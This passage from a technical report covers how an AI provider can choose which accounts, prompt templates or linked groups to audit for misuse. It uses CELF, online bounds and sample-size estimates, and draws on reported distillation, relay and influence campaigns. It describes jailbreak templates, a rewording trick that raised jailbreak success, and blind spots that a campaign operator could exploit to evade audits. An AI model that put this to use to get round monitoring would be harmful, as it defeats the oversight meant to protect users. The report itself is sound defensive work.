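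A provider can also make up for an imperfect selection by adding review hours. According to *Bicriteria Submodular Maximization* (2025), the gain-per-hour rule reaches at least 1 − ε of the best score for a given budget if it may use 1 + ln(1/ε) times that budget. For 95%, ε is 0.05 and the multiple is about 4, so a team with 160 hours is guaranteed at least 95% of the best score possible in 40. Quadrupling the hours is a large increase, but it is a worst case, and there is a much easier way to find out how good a particular selection is.

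### Four units and six hours

Suppose a team has six hours for auditing and four units to choose from. Three campaigns are equally likely, and each would involve 100 harmful requests. The letters A to D now stand for units, and the table shows how many harmful requests auditing each unit would avert.

| Unit | Hours | Campaign 1 | Campaign 2 | Campaign 3 | Total | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
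| A | 6 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 180 | 30 |
| B | 2 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 70 | 35 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Each expected score would be the total multiplied by the probability of a campaign. That probability is the same for all three, so we can compare the totals directly.

Ranking by gain alone selects A, which uses all six hours and averts 180 requests. Ranking by gain per hour selects B and D, which tie at 40 requests averted per hour, and then C. These three use five hours and avert 190 requests, and the remaining hour is too short for A. CELF compares the two totals and keeps B, C and D.

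### Recomputing fewer gains

Plain greedy selection recalculates the gain of every remaining unit at every step, because each choice can lower the value of the others. For a million conversations and 240 audits, that is about 240 million calculations. Lazy evaluation avoids most of them. It works because a unit's gain never rises as the selection grows, so a gain calculated at an earlier step is an upper limit on the current one.

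The program keeps the units in a list, ordered by their most recently calculated gains. At each step it recalculates only the top unit's gain. If the new gain is at least as high as the next unit's old gain, no other unit can have a higher gain, so the program selects the top unit. Otherwise it moves that unit down to its new place and repeats the step with the new top unit.

In the example, the program first calculates all four gains per hour and selects B. D now has the highest remaining gain, 40. Recalculating it gives 40 again, because D concerns a different campaign from B, so the program selects D. C is next with 35. Its recalculated gain is also unchanged and exceeds A's old figure of 30, so the program selects C. A's true gain has by then dropped to 80 requests, or about 13 per hour, but the program never has to calculate it. It makes six calculations instead of nine.

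The saving grows with the number of units, since most of them never come near the top of the list. According to Stanford's course notes, lazy evaluation takes as long as the plain method in the worst case but is much faster on average. As long as returns diminish, it always gives a selection that plain greedy selection could have made, so it doesn't affect the guarantee. But if reading one click-farm account makes another more valuable, the old figure for the second account is too low, and the program may leave that account at the bottom of the list.

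### Measuring the loss afterwards

The 63% and 42.9% guarantees hold before anyone has looked at the data. Once there is a selection, one more round of calculations gives the *online bound*, a ceiling on the best possible score. Comparing the selection's score with this ceiling usually gives a much better estimate of how far the selection could be from the best.

The ceiling is the score of the final selection plus the gains from an imaginary second budget of the same size. Unselected units fill this second budget in order of gain per hour, where a unit's gain is how much it would add to the final selection. If the last unit doesn't fit whole, only the part that fits counts.

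The reasoning is similar to the proof for equal costs. Adding the best selection to the chosen one would give a score at least as high as the best selection's. The increase would be no more than the sum of the gains from adding each unit separately. Those units fit within one budget, so their total gain can't exceed the largest total from any set of units that fits within the budget.

In the example, A is the only unselected unit. B already averts 80 requests in campaign 1 and C averts 70 in campaign 2, so A would add nothing in either. In campaign 3, A would raise the number averted from 40 to 60, a gain of 20. A fills the fresh budget exactly, so the ceiling is 190 + 20 = 210, and the selection achieves at least 190/210, or about 90%, of the best possible score. The selection is in fact optimal, because a team that audits A has no time for anything else, but the bound isn't tight enough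 to prove it.

The calculation works for any selection, including one made by hand. If the team had chosen A, the fresh budget would hold B with a gain of 20, C with a gain of 10 and D with a gain of 0. The ceiling would again be 210, and A would achieve at least 86% of the best score. A provider could apply the calculation to the queue it already uses, such as the accounts with the highest classifier scores. If the ceiling is only slightly higher than the queue's score, replacing the queue with CELF would gain little under the assumptions in the table.

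The bound can also be very loose. On some data, according to Stanford's notes, it is worse than the 63% guarantee. This happens when many unselected units overlap with each other, because the bound adds up their gains as if they didn't. Suppose a team has chosen ten accounts, and a romance-scam campaign runs on 200 others. Auditing any one of the 200 would avert the same 30 harms. The bound adds 30 for each of ten more accounts from the campaign, which raises the ceiling by 300, although auditing all ten would avert only 30 harms.

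Campaigns with many interchangeable accounts are common enough for this to matter. If the provider can link the accounts, it can treat them as one unit and avoid counting the same harm ten times. Tang and colleagues also derived a tighter ceiling for unequal costs. They tested it on viral marketing, where the problem is to choose the people who will spread a product most widely, and could usually use it to show that the selection was much closer to the best than the 40.5% guarantee.

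### Results from blogs and water pipes

In *Cost-effective Outbreak Detection in Networks*, Leskovec and colleagues tested CELF on 45,000 blogs and 17,589 cascades of linked posts. CELF chose 100 blogs in 23 seconds, while plain greedy selection took four and a half hours, about 700 times as long. According to the online bound, the selection scored at most 13.8% below the best possible, compared with the 37% loss allowed by the equal-cost guarantee.

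CELF also did much better than rankings by popularity, which ignore overlap between blogs just as a ranking by harm score ignores overlap between conversations. It still chose popular blogs when every blog counted equally against the budget, and Leskovec's 2009 lecture slides, *CS 322*, list Instapundit and Michelle Malkin's blog among them. The blog results suggest that accounting for overlap can improve selection by far more than the few percentage points that Wang and colleagues gained by taking turns between groups of similar messages, though the comparison is rough because the two studies measured different things.

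Accounting for the number of posts on each blog also greatly reduced the amount of reading. A selection that ignored post counts required reading 10,710 posts. When each post counted against the budget, CELF found a selection with the same score and only 1,500 posts to read.

However, Leskovec notes that this way of counting led CELF to pick many small blogs that took part in few cascades. Each took so little time to read that even a small gain justified choosing it. The researchers therefore looked for selections between the two extremes, with few blogs and also few posts. A provider that counted only reading time would have the same problem, since an account with a single message would seem to take almost no time to audit. Opening a case, checking the account's details and recording a decision also take time, and adding perhaps five minutes per audit for this would correct most of the distortion.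 These results also come from the same stories that the program used to choose the blogs. The 2007 paper separately tested how well a selection does on later stories.

The water network was a larger problem, with 3.6 million simulated contaminations. *Efficient Sensor Placement Optimization for Securing Large Water Distribution Networks* describes it as 72 times larger than any problem in earlier work. The online bounds showed that the selected sensors usually achieved at least 95% of the best possible score. In a 2006 competition between research teams, the method produced the most placements that no other entry could beat on every measure at once.

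Here CELF was about ten times as fast as plain greedy selection, a useful speedup but much smaller than the one for blogs. The slow part was simulating the contaminations, which Leskovec reports took a cluster of 50 machines a month. An AI provider would probably also find it much harder to fill in the table with realistic campaigns than to run CELF on it.

### What the guarantee leaves out

All of these percentages compare a selection with the best one for the same budget. If a team has time for ten audits, and the ten best would avert only 2% of the expected harm, then 63% of the best is about 1.3% of the harm. Even a selection that scores 100% can avert very little harm, so it is sensible to check the gains as well as the percentage. When all audits cost the same, the first ten units of a greedy selection of 20 are also the greedy selection for ten, so the program's list shows how much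 harm each additional audit would avert. If the twentieth would still avert almost as much as the first, the provider has far too few reviewers, and a better algorithm will not make up for the shortage.

The comparison also assumes a single budget and a score that never falls. A cap on wrongful flags, discussed earlier under false alarms, is a second limit, and Baliga and colleagues' result doesn't extend to multiple limits. A provider could still run CELF and skip any unit that would break the cap, but it shouldn't then claim the 42.9% guarantee.

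The score is an average over scenarios, so a high percentage doesn't mean that every serious campaign is found. In the example with X, Y and Z, greedy selection averts 100 harms in one campaign and 60 in the other. When there are more campaigns than audits, it may miss small or unlikely ones entirely, and an operator who knew this could design a campaign to be missed. Selecting for the worst campaign instead of the average requires different rules.

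Finally, the best selection is only the best according to the provider's own table. Moderate errors in that table weaken the guarantee by a limited amount. If the estimated probability of every campaign is within 20% of the true one, the estimated score of any selection is also within 20% of its true score, because the score is a sum weighted by those probabilities. In the worst case, the estimated score is 20% too high for the greedy selection and 20% too low for the best one. The guarantee then falls from 63% to 63% × 0.8/1.2, or about 42%.

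No such calculation is possible for a campaign that is missing from the table. Its estimated probability is zero, so auditing its accounts appears to avert nothing, and neither the greedy selection nor the supposedly best one will include them. If a provider lists only phishing campaigns, CELF may come within 5% of the best way to find phishing while an extortion campaign runs for months. The online bound uses the same table, so it won't reveal the problem either.

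## What counts as a sensor, a cascade and a cost in deployment logs

To run CELF, a provider needs a list of units it could audit, a cost for each one, and a table of detection times. Water engineers can list the junctions on a map of the pipes, and nearly all of them will still exist next year. A provider can divide its logs in several ways, and some of the resulting units exist for only a few days. The choice of unit also affects whether auditors can detect a campaign at all.

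### Sensors keep watching, but audits look back

A water sensor stays in place and raises the alarm when the poison arrives, whereas an ordinary audit is a single reading of what the logs already contain. Account 1 in the phishing example has a detection time of one day, as if an audit worked like a sensor. That time is right only if a person or a model keeps rereading the account and notices the first revealing request on the day it appears.

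Suppose the team audits a batch of accounts on day five of the phishing campaign, which harms 100 people a day for ten days. Account 1 has contained evidence of the campaign since day one and account 2 since day four. Auditing either account would reveal the campaign on day five and avert the same 500 harms. Auditing an account on day five would avert none if its first revealing request comes on day seven.

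The score is therefore simpler for a single batch. It adds up the harm still to come from every ongoing campaign that has already left evidence in at least one selected unit. This is weighted coverage, so the greedy guarantees still apply. The provider also needs less information, because it only has to estimate whether a unit already contains evidence. To benefit from early detection, it would have to keep a watchlist and read the same units repeatedly.

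### Five possible units

Providers don't appear to publish how long their audits take, so the reviewer times in this table are rough assumptions.

| Unit | How long it lasts | What one audit can reveal | Reviewer time | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Minutes to days | A harmful exchange, but often not its purpose | Minutes | One exchange |
| Account | Days to years | How one customer's requests fit together | Hours | A whole history, sometimes of many people |
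| Linked group | As long as the operator keeps the same infrastructure or habits | Most of a campaign | Days, including the linking | Many histories, some perhaps linked by mistake |
| Prompt template | Weeks to months | A technique and the accounts that use it | Minutes, plus a search of the logs | Low if nobody reads the users' own questions |
| Time slice of an account | As long as the provider chooses | Whatever happened in that period | Adjustable | Part of a history |

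Conversations take little effort to read, but the evidence of misuse often lies outside them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a grey zone of requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, that can be innocent or abusive depending on the context. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extreme case. A China-based studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on its dating apps, and over two weeks these personas talked to at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and no single exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money from it.

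A linked group of accounts is the closest match to the campaign itself. But someone has to link the accounts first, and mistakes in linking can attach innocent customers to a campaign or leave out half its accounts.

A prompt template is the fixed part of a prompt, to which users add their own requests. It can outlast the accounts that use it. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) found a highly effective jailbreak prompt that had stayed online for more than 240 days.

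Auditing jailbreak templates can also protect users' privacy. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested a program that separates a suspected jailbreak template from the user's own question, combines it with several questions already known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. When set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless prompts, the program missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks. A provider could run this check without anyone reading users' questions. It would show whether a template works, but not who is using it or why.

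Time slices help with accounts that are too large to read in full. A short slice is enough when the same evidence appears every day, but not when it builds up slowly. Slices can also be combined with other groupings. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) planted AI-written messages in real social media data, scored each message, and pooled the scores by user, topic and time. The planted campaigns showed up clearly in the pooled scores. Public posts differ from private conversations with a model, but a provider could pool its classifier scores in the same way before choosing what to read.

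### Accounts created after the selection

A watchlist drawn up on Monday can't include an account opened on Tuesday. The new account has no column in the table of detection times, so CELF can't select it, no matter how much harm auditing it would prevent.

Misuse accounts can be very short-lived. Anthropic describes one that somebody created with a randomly generated email address shortly before using it. The account passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A team that updated its watchlist weekly might never have had the chance to select it.

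The simplest remedy is to rerun the selection every day. The table then includes accounts that first appeared yesterday, although their value has to be estimated from only one day of history.

Another remedy is to select something existing that new accounts are likely to share, such as a template, a payment method or a network of proxies, which relay traffic and hide its origin. A provider could also adopt a standing rule, such as reading accounts less than a week old that connect through a known proxy. Nobody knows in advance how many accounts will match, so the rule has no fixed cost. To fix the cost, the provider can read at most ten matching accounts a day, chosen at random. It can then treat the rule as a unit and check in its logs how soon it would have exposed earlier campaigns.

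### Techniques that spread between users

Jailbreak prompts that users copy from each other form cascades, and Shen and colleagues measured the public part of this process. They collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023, mainly on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept working on jailbreaks for more than 100 days and produced nine each on average.

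The blog method depends on past participation predicting future participation. A blogger who linked to political stories last year will probably do so again, so a program can use old cascades to choose which blogs to read this year. The 28 persistent accounts resemble such blogs, but the 632 accounts that shared a single prompt do not, because one appearance gives little reason to expect another.

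All of these are accounts on forums and websites, and a provider may not know which of its customers they belong to. But it can read the forums at little cost and without opening anyone's conversations. Anthropic lists open sources among the ways its investigators find concerning activity. The best sensor for a spreading jailbreak may therefore be outside the logs.

The best forum to monitor can change within months. Shen and colleagues found that Discord and Reddit supplied most jailbreak prompts until August 2023, but websites supplied more than 75% from September onwards. A provider that picked its forums in the spring would have missed most new prompts by the autumn.

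It is much harder to trace how jailbreaks spread in a provider's logs. Piet and colleagues describe a process in which a few people discover a jailbreak and many others then adopt it. Privacy restrictions ruled out tests on providers' traffic, so they simulated a jailbreak's popularity from votes on a website where people shared jailbreaks. Their data can't show whether the same customers tend to adopt new jailbreaks early, and a provider would need to know that before using accounts as sensors in the way outbreak detection uses blogs.

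Their results on templates are more encouraging. A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later, so most of the later prompts still resembled the early ones. But a provider has to search for similar wording as well as exact copies. In a test by Shen and colleagues, changing 10% of the words in the most effective jailbreaks raised their success rate against a late-2023 version of ChatGPT from 48% to 86%, probably because the altered prompts no longer matched what its safeguards were built to recognise.

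Both studies use data from 2023, when people wrote many jailbreaks themselves and passed them around. Techniques may spread differently now that users can ask an AI model to write a new variant each time.

### Many accounts under one controller

When one organisation controls all the accounts, it decides which of them take part in a campaign, and when. The largest documented example is a campaign of distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Companies often distil their own models legitimately, but according to Anthropic, operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba covertly distilled Claude in more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At the campaign's peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 860 per account. Alibaba's software added the same fixed prompt to each request to make Claude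 write out its reasoning, which the company then used to train its Qwen models.

As in the phishing example with 200 accounts, one audit is enough if the auditor then searches the logs for the shared wording. The template is the best unit here because auditing it takes a few minutes of reading and one search, whichever of the 3,500 accounts the auditor opens.

Past participation is a poor guide, though. Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. Anthropic banned the first, which contained nearly 5,000 accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Accounts selected from the campaign's early record would no longer have worked.

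Even the size of such a group is uncertain. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* gives figures of nearly 25,000 accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges, from a separate disclosure to US officials. The two counts may cover different periods, or Anthropic may have changed its view of which accounts belonged together.

A campaign can also do a lot of harm while leaving little in the logs that looks harmful. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described an influence operation called Dark Clark. Russian operatives appear to have controlled a supposed research centre in Latin America, and much of their activity aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation there. OpenAI rated the operation's impact at 5 on a scale of 1 to 6, the first it had disrupted at that level.

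The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases OpenAI didn't see them use it to create campaign material. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published was original research by local employees who apparently didn't know who they were working for.

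Some of the best evidence was therefore office paperwork. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, explains that details about wages, hiring and firing in the reports led OpenAI to conclude that the Russian group probably ran the centre. A harm classifier would probably give a report about salaries a low score. The operators also used ChatGPT for forged documents and scripts for fake recordings, which a classifier might flag more readily, but a single forgery would not have shown who controlled the centre.

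The false stories spread through news outlets and social media, where OpenAI's logs could not record who repeated them. The logs are also unreliable evidence of the harm done, because the operators took credit in their reports for events they had nothing to do with.

### Relays that forward other people's requests

A relay passes requests from its own customers to an AI model through accounts it controls, so one account may contain messages from many people who don't know each other.

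According to Anthropic, Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, ran a relay of this kind. Over ten days it forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, then showed customers the answers as if they had come from Kimi. It also saved at least some of the exchanges to train its own models. Xiaomi, another Chinese company, replayed its users' past sessions through Claude to produce training data. Both companies sent far less traffic per account than Alibaba did in its campaign.

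| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba at its peak | 3,500 | 3 million | 1 day | 860 |
| Xiaomi | 1,500 | 400,000 | 20 days | 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | 300,000 | 10 days | 6 |

Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 5,380 belong to a relay like Moonshot's, and its team audits 500 accounts at random. The chance of opening at least one relay account is

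1 − (1 − 5,380/1,000,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 93%

On average the team would open 2.7 of them, but random audits could still miss the relay because a reviewer might not recognise these accounts. The reviewer would see about six requests a day in each, most of them probably as ordinary as fixing code or summarising a document. If the reviewer had a 5% chance of recognising an account as part of a relay, the team's chance of detecting the relay would fall from 93% to 13%. It would take 10,000 audits to raise it to 93% again.

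Random audits are also much less useful against small campaigns. If a campaign used 20 of the million accounts, the 500 audits would have only a 1% chance of including any of them, and an audit that did could still miss the campaign.

A longer time slice would help with the relay, because ten days of one account would contain about 56 requests, and a reviewer might notice that they seem to come from many different people. Metadata would probably help more. Most of Moonshot's accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, and thousands of new accounts with similar patterns of registration, payment or connection are suspicious as a group even if each one looks normal.

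An auditor who finds a relay still has to find the misuse that passes through it. The short-lived account with more than a dozen customers also belonged to a relay, and one customer used it to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. An auditor who read that application would learn nothing about the other customers. The relay's customers may also change from week to week, so the account's past content is a weak guide to what an auditor will find there next.

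### Attribution before enforcement

Anthropic tries to attribute suspicious proxy accounts to a particular organisation, instead of banning them one by one, so that it can act against the whole campaign. In the relay example, if a team banned the three accounts it had found at random, it would remove less than 0.1% of the network and warn the operator.

Proxy networks may serve several organisations at once. For example, some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Until investigators know who is behind the traffic, they can't tell whether it is one campaign or three, or how much harm an intervention would prevent.

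Attribution often relies on evidence that no single transcript contains. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a campaign of more than 13 million exchanges that the company traced to MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer. Investigators used request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, then checked the campaign's timing against MiniMax's public product plans. They detected the campaign while it was still active, before MiniMax released the model it was training.

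The disadvantage is delay, since each additional day of investigation at Alibaba's peak would have allowed almost 3 million more exchanges. The score can include a delay before the provider acts, but here the delay will differ between units. An account that the provider has already linked to others may lead to action within a day, while an isolated one may require weeks of work. The provider should therefore add a separate delay to each entry in the table.

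### Reviewer time and privacy

CELF requires each audit's cost in advance, but that cost depends on what the auditor finds. OpenAI uses AI agents and its coding tool Codex so that its staff can handle more investigations. Suppose an agent reads each account, a person spends one minute checking the agent's summary, and 5% of accounts need a four-hour investigation. The average cost is 1 + 0.05 × 240 = 13 minutes of staff time per account, so a team with 40 hours could expect to cover about 185 accounts.

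That average is too low for a good selection, which will contain more accounts that need investigating. If 20% of the accounts need it, the average time per account is 49 minutes, and the same 40 hours cover only 49 accounts. A provider should estimate the average from accounts that it selected in a similar way, and keep some hours in reserve.

Costs may also overlap. Tracing the proxies behind one account might take a day, while checking a second account against the same evidence might take ten minutes. CELF adds the full cost of each account, so it will overestimate the total. Treating the linked group as one unit with one cost avoids the problem if the links are correct.

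The loss of privacy from an audit is harder to measure in hours. The sessions that Chinese labs passed to Claude included names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people. Moonshot's customers thought they were using Kimi, and one of them had entered working passwords for the systems of several large companies. An auditor who opens an account that relays other people's messages may read the private messages of people who never chose to use the provider's model.

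A provider could add, say, an hour to the cost of each such account. It could instead limit how many accounts a person may open each week, although CELF's guarantee doesn't cover this second constraint. It could also let a person see only metadata and automated summaries until there was enough evidence to justify reading the messages.

A provider can't audit conversations it never stored, so their detection time is infinite. In May 2026, Anthropic investigated a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude. The platform used a service with zero data retention, meaning that the provider doesn't keep the content of the exchanges. But the platform's developers also used Claude through accounts outside that service, and an audit of those accounts could still have revealed what the developers were building.

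## Estimating the value of audits from past campaigns

The guarantees for greedy selection assume that a provider knows the probability P(i) of each campaign i and the time T(i, s) at which an audit of unit s would reveal it. In practice, the provider has to estimate both from campaigns it has investigated or simulated and from other organisations' reports.

### Sources of scenarios

Past investigations provide the most direct evidence. Once investigators know which accounts took part in a campaign, they can reread the logs and note the first day an audit of each account would have revealed the campaign. Those dates fill one row of the table.

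One inventory that could serve as a starting point is a set of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after finding them through automated safeguards and investigations. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, published by Anthropic, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, producing 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100. Of the 832 accounts, 574 used Claude to develop attack tools, mainly malware. Only 54 used it to move through a network after breaking in, but their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

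This is a detailed record of techniques, but it would fill in little of the table that CELF needs. It counts accounts, so an operator with 20 accounts would look like 20 campaigns. It describes what each account did but not when an auditor could first have noticed it. The risk score doesn't measure averted harm either. It adds the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so someone who built working malware can score highly without any known victim. Anthropic could probably recover many of the missing dates and links from its own logs, but outsiders can't.

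The inventory is also a selected sample. Guru and colleagues left out accounts that Anthropic had investigated and banned if they lacked enough detail to map onto the catalogue. Accounts that did little before the ban are probably underrepresented. All the included accounts broke the rules on cyber misuse, so a provider would need separate records for fraud and influence operations.

Even within cyber misuse, the mix changed quickly. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues found more accounts using Claude for work inside networks that attackers had already entered, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. A provider can't tell from the counts alone whether it should raise its P(i) for such campaigns or has just become better at finding them.

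Simulated campaigns avoid some of these gaps, because whoever runs the simulation knows which accounts took part and what they did each day. *TeleTwin* (2026) describes a simulation of crisis discussion on Telegram for testing whether detectors can find influence operations run with language models. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) uses generated attacks spread over sessions with different AI agents. Its results show how hard it is to work with a small audit budget. Of the 20 pairs of sessions that the program ranked as most likely to belong to the same campaign, only two did, and the top 100 included only five of the 1,728 true pairs. Simulations can supply detection times but not P(i), because their designers decide how often each kind of campaign occurs.

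Reports from other organisations can reveal campaigns that a provider has missed. Anthropic shares technical indicators and investigative findings with partners in government and industry. According to *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), Google has reported a distillation campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, and a US government advisory described campaigns that switch automatically to another route when they lose access to a model. Such reports give little evidence of when an audit would have exposed the same operator at another company. But a provider that receives one can search its own logs for the indicators and add a row to its table for any campaign it finds.

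### Testing a selection on later events

Even an accurate record of the past can lead to a poor selection for the future. Leskovec and colleagues (2007) chose blogs using six months of stories and scored the selection on the next six months. The program overfitted to accidents of the earlier data, choosing small blogs that had happened to join the right cascades, and its selection did much worse in the later period. When the researchers considered only blogs with at least one post a day, the gap nearly closed.

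The same could easily happen with accounts. Suppose an account held only two conversations last spring, both early in a large phishing campaign. Auditing it would have taken ten minutes and averted a lot of harm, so it looks like one of the most efficient audits in the table, even though the account may never be active again.

For accounts, the analogous restriction would be a minimum of regular activity, such as at least one conversation a day over the past month. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) gives a similar condition for its own account scores, which are meant for lasting identities that the platform can link and that participate repeatedly. The scores may fail for disposable accounts or one-off attacks.

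Misuse accounts are often disposable, so a minimum-activity rule would exclude many of the ones that matter. A provider should apply the rule only to accounts chosen for their past record, and cover new accounts with standing rules or random audits. The provider could also set a minimum for longer-lasting units, for example by considering only templates or payment methods that appeared in at least three earlier campaigns.

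### How many campaigns are enough

Suppose a provider rescales averted harm so that every selection earns a reward between 0 and 1 in each scenario. It has records of N campaigns, drawn independently from the same distribution as future ones, and estimates a selection's score by averaging its rewards over them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, limits the chance that this estimate is wrong by more than a margin ε:

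P(error > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²)

This is enough for a selection that the provider fixed in advance. But a program that searches through many selections will favour those that look good by luck, so the estimates have to be accurate for all of them at once. There are (n choose k) ways to select k units from n. The chance that at least one estimate is wrong by more than ε is at most the sum of the separate chances, or 2 × (n choose k) × exp(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for N gives:

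N = [ln(n choose k) + ln(2/δ)] / (2ε²)

For 1,000 accounts out of a million, ln(n choose k) is about 7,903. With a margin of 0.1, the provider needs 7,903/0.02, or roughly 400,000 campaigns. The δ term adds fewer than 200 when δ is 5%. Even then, the selection that looks best could be 0.2 worse than the true best, since one estimate may be 0.1 too high and the other 0.1 too low. If the best selection would earn an average reward of only 0.05, a margin of 0.1 is too wide to be useful.

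No provider is likely to have records of 400,000 campaigns. Using coarser units sharply reduces the number needed, because there are far fewer possible selections to compare. Choosing ten linked groups out of a thousand requires about 2,900 campaigns for the same margin. With 832 independent campaigns, the margin for this choice would be about 0.19.

These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, because the calculation treats every selection as a separate opportunity for error, even though two selections that share 999 of their 1,000 accounts have almost the same score. Knowing how campaigns behave can also reduce the number needed. In *Sample Complexity Bounds for Influence Maximization*, Sadeh, Cohen and Kaplan (2019) studied how many simulations it takes to choose the people who will spread something most widely through a network. They showed that, under standard models of spreading,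 far fewer are enough than the simple calculation requires if the process lasts only a few steps. *Efficient Algorithms for Influence Maximization in General Models and Observed Cascades* (2026) improves on the calculation in a similar way, replacing the number of people in the network with the number of steps. These results might help with jailbreaks that users copy from each other, but accounts under one controller don't follow such a model.

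Serdyukova (2026), in *Finite-sample certification of coverage regret for budgeted document selection*, offers a sharper approach that doesn't need a spreading model. She studies how to choose a few documents for an AI model's reference library without knowing what users will ask. A query's coverage is the relevance of the best document chosen, just as a campaign's averted harm depends on the earliest detection. Documents therefore correspond to units of review, and queries correspond to campaigns.

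Her method chooses a selection using one sample of queries, then checks it on a fresh sample by measuring the difference in coverage between it and each competitor. If two selections perform almost identically on most queries, the difference varies little and a smaller sample is enough to estimate it well. Hoeffding's inequality does not take this into account and allows for the largest possible variation.

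A simulation allowed up to three of 30 documents to be chosen, which gave 4,526 possible selections. With 4,800 fresh queries, the Hoeffding method guaranteed that the chosen selection was within 0.134 of the best, while a bound that used the variation guaranteed 0.037. The chosen selection actually fell short of the best by about 0.004, so even the tighter guarantee was very cautious. All the guarantees held in each of 200 repetitions.

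To use this method, a provider would need a fresh random sample of campaigns with known detection times. Guarantees this tight would require thousands of campaigns. Serdyukova also proves that samples alone can't rule out a large difference on rare queries. If one campaign in a thousand is of a particular kind, a random sample of 832 would include none of that kind more than 40% of the time. Two selections that differ only in whether they would catch that kind would then look equally good.

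### Campaigns that earlier audits could find

All these calculations assume that the known campaigns are a random sample, but they are only the campaigns that earlier methods could find. Suppose a provider's classifier is poor at recognising extortion letters written in Portuguese. Few campaigns that use such letters are recorded, so their estimated probability is low. CELF then assigns them few audits, so next year's records again contain few of them.

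*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses the same loop mathematically. In its model, an officer visits one of two districts each day, chosen at random with probability proportional to the crimes recorded there so far. Any crime the officer discovers is added to the record and makes another visit to that district more likely. If a visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and 11% in the other, the officer eventually goes to the second district every time. If the rates are equal, the long-run split of visits depends on chance and the initial records, so the recorded totals never reveal that the districts are alike.

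Crimes reported by residents reduced this effect but didn't remove it. For an AI provider, the equivalent is tips from victims, outside researchers or other companies, which don't depend on where auditors looked. Providers also have an advantage over the police in this model, because their classifiers scan accounts that nobody audits. But if they train those classifiers on confirmed cases, the same bias can get into the scores.

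Ensign and colleagues corrected the loop by giving less weight to discoveries in places the officer visited often. A crime found in a district that receives 90% of the visits counts for much less than one found in a district that receives 10%. With this change, simulations based on Oakland data settled near the true ratio of crime rates.

### A random share of audits

The general form of this correction is inverse-probability weighting. If qⱼ is the probability that the provider would choose unit j for an audit, and yⱼ is the harm found there, the estimated total harm is the sum of yⱼ/qⱼ over the audited units. This works only if every unit has some chance of selection. CELF gives every unselected unit a probability of zero, so weighting cannot account for the harm in those units. Some audits therefore have to be chosen at random.

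Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 10,000 have high classifier scores. It audits 400 of these and 100 of the other 990,000, choosing at random within each group, and finds 40 harmful accounts in the high-scoring group and one in the other. Of the 41 harmful accounts found, 98% have high scores. Each high-scoring account had a 4% chance of being audited, so the 40 found there represent about 1,000. In the other group the chance was 1 in 9,900, so the one found there represents about 9,900. By this weighted estimate, about 91% of all harmful accounts have low scores.

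The estimate for the low-scoring group depends on a single account, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 250 to 54,000. Such wide intervals are the method's usual weakness, because small probabilities produce large weights. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) uses a common remedy, dividing by the sum of the weights actually drawn, which makes the estimate less variable but slightly biased.

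To estimate P(i), the provider needs to weight each campaign by the inverse of the chance that random audits reach at least one of its accounts, calculated as in the relay example. With 500 random audits among a million accounts, that chance is 9.5% for a campaign of 200 accounts and 0.25% for a campaign of five. Each 200-account campaign found this way therefore represents about ten campaigns of its size, and each five-account campaign about 400. This assumes that one audit is enough to recognise a campaign and that investigators then find all its accounts. Random selection removes the bias from where auditors choose to look, but the estimate will still undercount campaigns they fail to recognise.

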